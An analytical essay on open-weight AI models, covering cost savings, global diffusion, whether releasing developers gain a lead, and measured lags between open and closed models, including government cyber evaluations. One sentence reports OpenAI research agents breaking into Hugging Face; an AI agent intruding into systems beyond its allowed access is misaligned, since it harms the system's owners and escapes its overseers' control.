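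They then calculated what would happen if customers switched from closed models to open ones wherever the open model was cheaper and had better scores. Spending would fall by about 71%. Extrapolating from this, they estimate savings of $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. That figure is very rough, because it assumes that the rest of the market resembles OpenRouter and that customers care only about price and benchmarks. Nagle also advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, as its chief economist.

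Customers may have had good reasons to pay more. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle 2025) suggests that these include the work of changing models, trust in established companies, and contractual assurances that hosts of open models may not offer. It also suggests that some reasons were mistaken, since some firms hadn't heard of the newest open models and some believed that a Chinese model would expose their data even if they ran it on their own machines. Nathan Lambert adds in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that many of the improvements in the best closed models don't seem to show up on public benchmarks. If he is right, part of the apparent saving would come from accepting lower quality.

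Evidence on prices also suggests that customers don't treat models as interchangeable. In OpenRouter's own study, *State of AI* (2026), models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Among hosts selling the same model, Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host that cut its price by 10% gained slightly more than 10% in use. Customers seem to choose a model largely for reasons other than price and then look for a cheap host.

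The underuse that Nagle and Yue found has not lasted on OpenRouter, if Tunguz's figure of 69% is right. Some customers switched from closed models, including the startup Lindy, which moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek. Its chief executive told CNBC that this saved millions, The Decoder reported. But OpenRouter's weekly volume grew about 29-fold in the year to November 2026, so much of the growth must be new work rather than work moved from closed models. Yicai Global adds that models from outside China remain highly competitive for the tasks that customers pay most for, so the open models' share of revenue may be well below their share of tokens.

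Nagle and Yue also did the opposite calculation, which is more relevant to whether openness is necessary. They estimated that total spending would rise by only 1% to 3.5% if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed models that performed at least as well. The increase is small because cheap closed models already existed and few people were using open ones. The estimate probably understates what open models contribute. It assumes closed models' prices would stay the same, but their developers could charge more without open competition. Open models also now have a much larger share of use. Even so, such a small increase makes it hard to argue that AI needed open models to spread through business.

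### How far closed services reach

Consumer use shows more clearly that diffusion doesn't need openness. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, estimated visits to 20 American and Chinese AI websites from 135 countries. Monthly visits rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to 8.2 billion in August 2025, and American sites, the largest of which run closed models, received about 93% of them. *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, points out that web traffic misses organisations that download a model and run it themselves. But closed services have reached a very large public even without counting those organisations.

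AI use grew faster in South Korea than in any other country in the second half of 2025, rising from 25.9% to 30.7% of working-age people, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Microsoft credits government policy, a craze for pictures made with ChatGPT, and improvements in the models' Korean. OpenAI's free model had once scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam, and its successors scored 75 and then 100. Few Koreans used DeepSeek. So a closed developer produced one of the quickest expansions on record, partly by solving a language problem that supporters of openness often expect local developers to solve.

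Defenders of open release can reply that closed services work poorly for some users, including people in countries where American companies don't operate, people on low incomes, and organisations that can't send their data elsewhere.

The reply has some support from countries cut off from American services. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also runs a free chatbot, and Microsoft credits both for its spread. In Africa, partnerships with Huawei also helped. AP's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) noted that DeepSeek was often most common where it was the default chatbot. A free but closed Chinese chatbot might have attracted many of the same people. But open weights make access more secure, since a Russian company can keep running its copy even if DeepSeek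 shuts down the chatbot.

The low prices of open models matter less directly to people on low incomes than to local companies. Wang and Siler-Evans point out that most individuals use free versions of chatbots, so they never see the difference in price. A local company that wants to build a service for farmers or clinics has to pay for every token or rent the computers itself.

Microsoft's figures for rich and poor countries give little support to the claim that openness is enough for diffusion. Good open models were available throughout the period in the table, but the gap between rich and poor countries kept growing.

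| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The figures are shares of working-age people who use AI. Those for 2026 come from two news reports on Microsoft's data, Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe* and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the relative gap between them stayed about the same. If free weights were enough, poorer countries should be catching up.

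The measure is crude because Microsoft estimates use from data its own products collect, and counts anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools even once. It put use in China at 16.4% in early 2026, while the official Chinese count of more than 600 million users is over 40% of the population. The broad difference in use between rich and poor countries is still credible, because its causes are well known. Nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity, an internet connection and a computer, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, and publishing a model's weights does not provide those basics.

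Language is a stronger argument for openness. Even after allowing for income and internet access, the same report found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text available for training. OpenAI had good reason to improve its models' Korean because it had millions of potential customers in South Korea, but it has much less reason to improve their Chichewa, which is widely spoken in Malawi. Open weights let people in Malawi try to improve a model's Chichewa themselves, if they can find the engineers and the text.

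Organisations with sensitive data also have some closed options. Nagle and Yue expect many security-conscious firms to sign contracts directly with closed developers. Open weights are indispensable when the law or an organisation's own rules forbid sending data to any outside company and no closed developer will install its model on the organisation's machines. Nobody knows how common this is, because public statistics don't cover models that run privately.

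### Who gains from openness

The evidence therefore favours the modest claim that openness speeds up diffusion. The evidence is strongest for software companies that process large amounts of text and can compare models and hosts. They save a lot per token, and by 2026 those on OpenRouter were mostly choosing open models. The evidence is also fairly strong for places that American companies don't serve, though a free chatbot explains much of the growth there. Open weights have made little direct difference to the typical office worker or student in a rich country, but competition from open models may have made closed services cheaper.

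Openness is necessary only for organisations that must run a model themselves and for communities whose needs no closed developer wants to meet. These users could matter a great deal to a particular country, especially if they include its hospitals or armed forces, but diffusion in general doesn't require openness.

Almost all this evidence concerns access and adoption, and much less is known about productive use. *Beyond the Binary* notes that few studies have examined the economic effects of open-weight models. A firm that cuts its AI bill by 90% gains something even if it changes nothing else, but the savings cover only part of the cost of reorganising its work. The leadership argument's first premise holds only in a weaker form, that open release helps AI spread sooner and to more people. The argument then supports only a weaker conclusion, that open release may affect who leads but does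 not decide it.

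## Whether the actor that releases a model gains the lead

The leadership argument also requires that the developer that releases a model, or its country, gains more from it than other users do. In October 2026, Inc. Russia reported that the American company Coinbase had halved its AI spending, according to Coinbase's chief executive, by switching to Moonshot's Kimi and to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Coinbase keeps that saving, while Moonshot and Z.ai gain only if they get something in return, such as money, better models, staff or influence.

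### Why free copying weakens the gain

People who download an open model usually owe its developer nothing, and those who rent it from a host pay the host. In July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. A firm that processed ten billion tokens a month could save $1,000 a month by using the outside host, which had spent nothing on training the model.

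The companies that adapt and run Chinese models are often American. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI research agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed to run faster. Z.ai gained publicity but earned no fee, because Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines.

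Moonshot has tried to recover some of the gain through its licences. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 Thinking required companies with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot was worried about American companies using Chinese models without saying so. The worry was reasonable, since Cursor acknowledged using a Moonshot model only after long speculation, according to Thorbecke's *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence for K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's flagship of autumn 2026, keeps the naming rule and, like K3's, makes large hosts sign an agreement. Such terms may be effective against big, visible companies, but they make the model less open and so take away some of the freedom that attracts users.

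### Outside improvements

Outsiders contribute to open-source software through pull requests, proposed changes that maintainers can merge into the original. Intel and AMD regularly write code for the Linux operating system so that it runs well on their chips, and other users benefit too. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains that open weights don't work this way because an outsider who can't see the training data can't reliably predict how a change to the weights will affect the rest of the model. Developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, but the company has no dependable way to merge them into the next Qwen.

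Alibaba can still learn from its open releases. Nathan Lambert, who visited Chinese laboratories in April 2026, said in Huxiu's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026) that Chinese teams had learned from frequent releases what developers want from an open model. But he thinks American developers of closed models learn more because they see how customers use their services, and that this has made their models easy to use for programming. Developers don't get this data when people download a model and run it themselves. Moonshot collects some through its own paid service, but it could do that without publishing the weights.

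A release also helps the developer's competitors. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading American companies, forbid equivalent use of their models' outputs.

### Recruits and reputation

A strong open model can make an unknown laboratory famous. Lambert describes open release as a pragmatic way for Chinese teams to win customers and a presence in the industry. Thorbecke says it brings small laboratories prestige and global attention. She also cites a former employee of the code-sharing site GitHub who regards open source as a talent pipeline and one reason China produces about half of the world's AI researchers.

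Fame has not drawn many researchers from the United States to China. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Some prominent people returned, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But Qian reports that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do and have too little computing power to test new ideas freely. Most of that period came before the Chinese open models became famous, so the figures can't rule out a later effect, but reputation would probably have to outweigh large differences in pay and computing power.

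### Standards and developer habit

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that a country may come to set the technical standards if programmers everywhere learn to build on its models. It predicts that the country whose models become the building blocks of AI will collect the commercial returns and have lasting influence over security and standards.

Companies outside China now build on Chinese models. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped to fund and which was Japan's largest model at its launch in March 2026, is built on DeepSeek V3. Outsiders discovered this from its configuration files, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that, among companies that pitch to the firm and use open models, about 80% use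 Chinese ones. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) misstates this as 80% of all American startups, a much broader claim.

Google's Chromium, the open-source code behind its Chrome browser, shows how openness can give a company control. Nobel and colleagues point out that Microsoft Edge and Brave have become repackaged versions of Chromium, which gives Google outsized control over how the web develops. An AI developer might seem to have even more control, because it keeps the training data and so decides what the next version will be like.

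But a company that dislikes the next Qwen can try Kimi or GLM instead. It has to retest its instructions and repeat any fine-tuning, which takes work, but its customers may never notice the change. Many programs that run open models work with models from several developers. DoorDash was using Meta's Llama in 2024, and by October 2026 it was sending some simple tasks to Kimi. Other companies avoid Chinese models whatever their quality. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) cites several people who said their organisations couldn't use them for reasons of branding or compliance.

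### Chips and cloud services

A company can profit from giving a model away if it also sells something that the model's users need. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that developers who ran open Qwen models on their own machines would also need cloud computing for their finished products. Jordamøn links this strategy to Alibaba Cloud's results. The division's revenue reached $4.15 billion in the last quarter of 2025, up 18% from a year earlier, and its sales of AI-related products had grown at triple-digit rates for nine straight quarters.

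Those figures fit Wu's argument but don't establish it, since demand for computing also rose for other reasons and the totals don't show which customers came because of an open model. Lambert also notes that the United States has many intermediaries that resell models and computing power, whereas Chinese companies tend to keep these businesses in-house. So an open model from Alibaba probably brings Alibaba Cloud more business in China than in America, while Moonshot has no comparable cloud business to benefit.

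Chipmakers may gain as well. According to the Jamestown Foundation, once a developer publishes a model's weights, Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products directly to it, which makes developers less dependent on Nvidia's CUDA software. This could help China even if the model's developer earns nothing. Chinese chips are still a serious limitation, because it takes four of Huawei's to match one of Nvidia's and production can't meet demand. Nvidia also gains when people run a Chinese model on its hardware. In all these cases, the profit goes to whoever owns the cloud or makes the chips, which may not be the developer that released the model.

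### What the model says

A model might also spread its home country's politics abroad. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese developers must run a battery of tests on their models before release, and that the overwhelming majority of that work concerns political and social content. A foreign government that builds a national chatbot on such a model could unintentionally produce one that stays silent on the same subjects in Chinese politics.

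Releasing a Chinese model openly weakens Beijing's influence over what foreign users read, because whoever adapts the model can retrain it to answer differently. A closed chatbot would give Beijing firmer control. It is also much harder to show that filtered answers change anyone's opinions than to show that developers filter them.

Diplomatic influence may be a more reliable benefit of releasing models. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Homeland Security News Wire points out that an institution that can spread Chinese models can also ration them. Rationing would work only on future models, since countries would keep the weights they already had.

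### The precedent of open-source software

Free software has circulated for four decades, so it can show whether a country gains from something that everyone else can copy. In *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, Nagle (2019) studied a French directive of September 2012 that told government departments to favour open-source software when they bought or substantially revised their systems. The directive was meant to save money, so any wider benefit was unintended.

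Nagle counted contributions to open-source projects on GitHub from January 2009 to September 2016. He had about 62 million from 22 countries, placed by the location that roughly half of contributors give in their profiles. He then compared the change in France after the directive with the change elsewhere over the same period. In simplified form, his equation is:

contributions = a × France + b × after + c × (France × after) + controls

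"France" is 1 for France and 0 for other countries, and "after" is 1 once the directive was in force. The coefficient a measures any lasting difference between France and the other countries, b measures the change common to all countries, and c measures the extra change in France. If contributions rose by 100 elsewhere and by 150 in France, c would be 50.

Contributions from France rose by nearly 600,000 a year more than the comparison predicted. Paying programmers to write the same code would have cost about $20 million a year. Anyone in the world could use that code, so Nagle also looked for benefits that stayed in France:

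| Outcome in France | Estimated yearly effect |
|---|---|
| Companies using open-source software | 0.6% to 5.4% more |
| New IT startups | 9% to 18% more |
| People employed in IT jobs | 6.6% to 14% more |
| Software patents | 5% to 16% fewer |

Nagle thinks the fall in patents is probably harmless, because many economists think software patents hold back innovation. He repeated the analysis of contributions for Italy, which passed a very similar law at almost the same time but never enforced it. Italy didn't see the same increase, so a general European trend is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is weaker evidence against other changes within France, such as separate support for startups. The effect on employment also looks very large for a purchasing rule.

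If Nagle is right, a country can gain from open software even though its rivals can use the same code. But France gained by using and contributing to software that mostly originated elsewhere. The study therefore supports the view that openness helps the countries that adopt a technology well, which is closer to Ding's theory than to the claim that the supplier comes out ahead.

The comparison with AI also fails on participation, which seems to have benefited France most. A French programmer could read a project's whole source code, change any part of it and learn the trade by doing so. Programmers can also start a fork, an independent version of the project. Apple built Darwin, the core of its Mac operating system, this way from open-source code. Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into a competitor to Llama 3, because Meta withheld the training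 data. They compare published weights to a cake, from which nobody can work out the exact ingredients and method. Training a new frontier model also costs far more than starting a software project. People can still build companies on open weights and learn from adapting them, so some of the French gain may carry over.

Brookings cites Linux and Android as evidence that open systems can support very profitable products, but concedes that the analogy is imperfect. Many companies profit from Linux and none owns it, whereas Google gives away Android's code and earns money from the search engine and app store that come with most Android phones. A developer that hopes to lead by releasing models needs something like Google's position.

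### Meta's loss of its place

Meta was the leading supplier of open models in 2024. Downloads of its Llama models were growing tenfold each year, and Goldman Sachs and AT&T were among the users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted that Llama would overtake closed models as Linux had overtaken many commercial systems.

Llama fell behind. Critics alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated Llama 4's training data. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta also offered new staff pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so it still had to pay heavily to recruit despite Llama's fame. In September 2025 Qwen replaced Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face.

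Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Fortune (2026) described it as even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Developers who had built on Llama could keep their copies, but Meta's best new model was closed to them. Meta began selling access to Muse Spark in July, according to La Nación's *Mark Zuckerberg pide a EE.UU. abrir el juego de la IA* (2026).

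Meta then returned to open release with weaker models than its best. Muse Glimmer came out in August and can run on a personal computer with one graphics card. On 15 October Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights and which Wang called the most capable American open-weight model to date. Three days earlier, as AFP's *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reported, Meta had announced two stronger closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full. Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 scored higher than Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of how well AI agents complete coding tasks, according to The Indian Express. Outside hosts including Groq and Together AI sell access to Muse Spark Open, and developers can get the weights through Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Mint, *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance*, 2026), so other companies will earn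 much of the money from running it.

Meta probably fell behind for reasons unrelated to openness, but its large following gave it little protection once better models appeared. Developers' habits, Llama's reputation and years of outside work on it did not keep Meta in first place among open suppliers, let alone give it the best model overall.

### Chinese laboratories hold some models back

Several Chinese developers now also keep some of their strongest models closed.

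| Developer | Kept closed | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen4-Max | Qwen3.8-Max, many smaller Qwen models |
| Z.ai | GLM-5-Turbo | GLM-5.2 |
| Tencent | Flagship Hunyuan models, as of April 2026 | Some other models |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 | ERNIE 4.5 |
| Moonshot | | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Alibaba has alternated between closed and open releases. It kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025 and released three closed models within three days in the spring of 2026. By August, The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) listed Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models. In November, Alibaba kept its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed and promised smaller open versions, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro that month,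 but had left material on cyberattacks out of the training data to limit misuse.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the closures to a need for revenue. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI but only about $100 million into the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The Chinese government praised open source but did not fund it. In ChinaTalk's *Why a Chinese AI Lab's Product Lead Thinks AGI is "Inevitable"*, Richard Bian, who runs product operations for the Ling models at the Chinese payments company Ant, regards openness as a product strategy but sees gross margins as the real business problem. Outside hosts that offer a developer's open model at a lower price make that problem worse.

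Thorbecke warned in April against treating Alibaba as typical, and Moonshot's later releases support her view. She thinks abandoning openness could hurt China more than keeping it, because laboratories learn from one another's published models, which has sped up innovation across the country. China could benefit in this way even when the laboratory that pays for the training can't recover its costs. The closures suggest that developers use openness to win attention and customers, then charge for access when they need the income.

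### Whether use counts as catching up

Qian argued in ChinaTalk in December 2026 that Americans wrongly treat the popularity of Chinese open models as a sign that China is catching up at the frontier. She criticizes a set of claims, which she calls the "but China" bundle, that people use to argue that the United States can't risk slowing AI development. Some of the claims concern inputs such as talent, data and electricity, while others concern outcomes such as commercial success, open-weight use and diffusion. She thinks people confuse all of these with the separate question of which country has the most capable models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, China has stayed months behind. She thinks fear of losing a race leads people to generalize from a few striking examples.

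Another million downloads of K3 would not make K3 any better. Its popularity could still help China at the frontier if it brought in money for the next model or data to improve it, but closed developers collect both more reliably.

Brookings uses "leadership" more broadly, to mean strength in every category of model. It argues that the greatest threat to American leadership would be policies that hold back domestic open-weight developers. It compares a ban on Chinese models to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home while Chinese cars came to dominate markets elsewhere. Restrictions could cause the United States to lose its place as a supplier without making any Chinese model more capable, so Brookings and Qian can both be right.

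Brookings also expects people around the world to adopt the best models regardless of where they come from. But if they do, they will leave a Chinese supplier as readily as they left Meta, and a supplier's lead will last only as long as its models are the best available.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* shares Ding's view that wide use matters more than having the best model, at least once good models are cheap and plentiful. It warns Washington that Chinese companies are deploying "good enough" AI on a huge scale. Yet an American manufacturer that reorganises its factories around Alibaba's Qwen raises American productivity, possibly without Alibaba's knowledge.

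## How open release changes the distance between leaders and followers

A developer that publishes its weights also gives them to its rivals, so open release may change how far apart competitors are. Researchers usually express that distance as a lag, the time a follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached.

### Why openness could tighten a race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness would bring competitors closer together. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as possible. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front.

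A close race worries Bostrom because the leader can't pause without losing its place. He imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and can only be added once the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead could add it and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind. A larger lead also lets a developer stay ahead while using a safety measure that makes its system slower or less capable. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safeguard. Bostrom also sees an advantage in a close race, because it would make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

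Dario Amodei has since made a similar point about countries. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead over those in authoritarian countries allows. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

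Published weights are a narrower kind of openness than Bostrom had in mind, because they come without the training data or methods used to produce them.

### Why followers catch up anyway

Followers would catch up to some extent even if nobody published anything. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year. This also helps the biggest spenders, so they tend to reach new capabilities first while older ones spread.

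Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. If both trends applied to a new model, the cost of matching it would halve about every six and a half months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could then match the leader's present model after about 22 months, but the leader would have a better one by then.

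The leader's advantage can shrink if performance on a task has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves them. The advantage can also grow, because the biggest developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their improvements secret. Open release interrupts this process because, once a leader publishes a model's weights, a follower no longer has to wait until it can afford to train an equivalent model.

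### Who chooses to publish

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask which developers would want to publish in the first place. They describe the race as a game in which each developer has a baseline, the progress it makes alone. If it opens its model, it gains something from outside contributions and a better reputation, but its rivals gain too. Each developer cares about its margin over the best of its rivals:

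position = baseline + own gain from opening + gains from rivals' releases

payoff = own position − best rival's position

Suppose the leader's baseline is 10 and the follower's is 7, and each gains 1 from its own open release. The leader's release gives the follower another 2, but the follower's release gives the leader only 0.3, because the leader already knows most of what it contains.

| Leader | Follower | Leader's position | Follower's position | Leader's margin |
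|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Closed | Open | 10.3 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Open | Closed | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Open | Open | 11.3 | 10 | 1.3 |

The leader stays closed whatever the follower does, because opening would cut its lead from 3 to 2 if the follower is closed, or from 2.3 to 1.3 if the follower is open. Opening reduces the follower's deficit from 3 to 2.3 if the leader is closed, or from 2 to 1.3 if the leader is open, so the follower opens in either case. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its choice alone. If both opened, their combined progress would rise from 18.3 to 21.3, but the leader would give up part of its lead.

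With only two developers, each should release openly if it gains more than its rival does. Their baselines don't affect this comparison, so rank matters only because a leader's release usually helps its rival more than a follower's does. With three developers, rank matters directly. If a third developer has a baseline of 4 and its release would lift the second from 7 to 9, the third loses nothing from that lift, because the leader is still its best rival.

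Openness may therefore be a result of a developer's rank as well as a cause of it. Many developers that publish their best models are behind, but this doesn't show that publishing held them back or will put them ahead. Meta fits the pattern fairly well, since it published Llama while catching up and now keeps its strongest models closed. But the game leaves out money, and Meta's need for revenue could explain the change equally well.

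Leaders sometimes publish too. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before its much stronger closed model GPT-5. Mladenovic and colleagues also allow for partial opening, which can widen the leader's lead if its closest rival would gain little from a release. Suppose the leader starts at 10 and would gain 1 from opening fully. Its closest rival starts at 7 and would gain 0.5, while a weaker rival starts at 6 and would gain 2. The leader does best by opening two-thirds of the way, which puts it 3.33 ahead of both rivals, compared with 3 if it stayed closed or opened completely. Beyond two-thirds, the weaker rival would move into second place and gain faster than the leader.

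The game shows how rank could explain such choices, but Mladenovic and colleagues don't estimate the gains from actual releases. They also assume that a closed model gives rivals nothing, which is doubtful because rivals can train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation.

### The openness trap

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* describes how government efforts to help followers by making leaders publish more could backfire. In its model, an established developer sells access to a company that builds a product on its AI, and a competing developer arrives later. The company learns by working with the first developer's AI, so staying with that developer is cheaper. But whatever the first developer publishes also makes the competitor's AI easier to adapt.

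If this learning is weak, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that its customer will leave. If learning is somewhat stronger, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that leaving costs the customer more. If learning is very strong, it charges a low fee and publishes a lot, though not everything. The customer then uses the AI heavily and gains so much experience that it stays.

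A law requiring full openness can make this last strategy impossible, because the customer would leave anyway. The developer then raises its fee to earn what it can before the competitor arrives, and the customer does less with AI in the meantime. If that loss is greater than the later benefit from easier switching, everyone together is worse off, an outcome called the openness trap.

The trap can disappear if companies can take their experience with them to a new model. It may be uncommon in practice, since many companies already switch between Qwen, Kimi and GLM after some retesting. Still, because the trap is possible, a rule that helps the next competitor may not also help AI spread.

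### How far behind open models are

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI gave both kinds of model 70 cybersecurity tasks, ranging from beginner level to tasks for experts with more than ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

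AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated network also has no defenders trying to stop the attack. But the testers didn't try to get the most out of the open models, so they may have slightly underestimated them.

The research organisation Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to estimate that open models lagged the best models of any kind in general capability by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been clearly better. This rule is generous to open models, because Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and counted an open model as level if it won in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model had to have the higher score, the lag would be six months.

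The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. It estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test question on a shared scale, where a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

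DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with closed models that were only about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between these results and CAISI's. On a public test of fixing software, V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests probably better show how it will handle unfamiliar work. CAISI also chose its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak.

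In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 equal overall to a closed model from December 2025, and equal on cybersecurity to one from February 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later cybersecurity result for GLM-5.3.

| Tester and date of result | Skills | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best on each day | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
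| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, whole attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The figures aren't fully comparable. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, which is nearly the same as comparing open models with closed ones because the strongest open models are Chinese. AISI and CAISI also measure the lag on the day an open model is released, when it is shortest. If open developers released a model every three months that matched a four-month-old closed one, the lag would grow from four months to seven before each new release and average five and a half. Epoch AI averages the lag over many days, so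 its figure includes this growth.

All these estimates also leave out models that closed developers haven't released, so the actual gap between laboratories may be larger. The trend is unclear, since AISI found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag had risen from three months to four.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Some observers thought Kimi K3 had almost closed China's gap with the US. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that K3 ranked third in the world on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index soon after its July launch. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose report was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI",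 argued that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind.

K3 did much worse at attacking computer systems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

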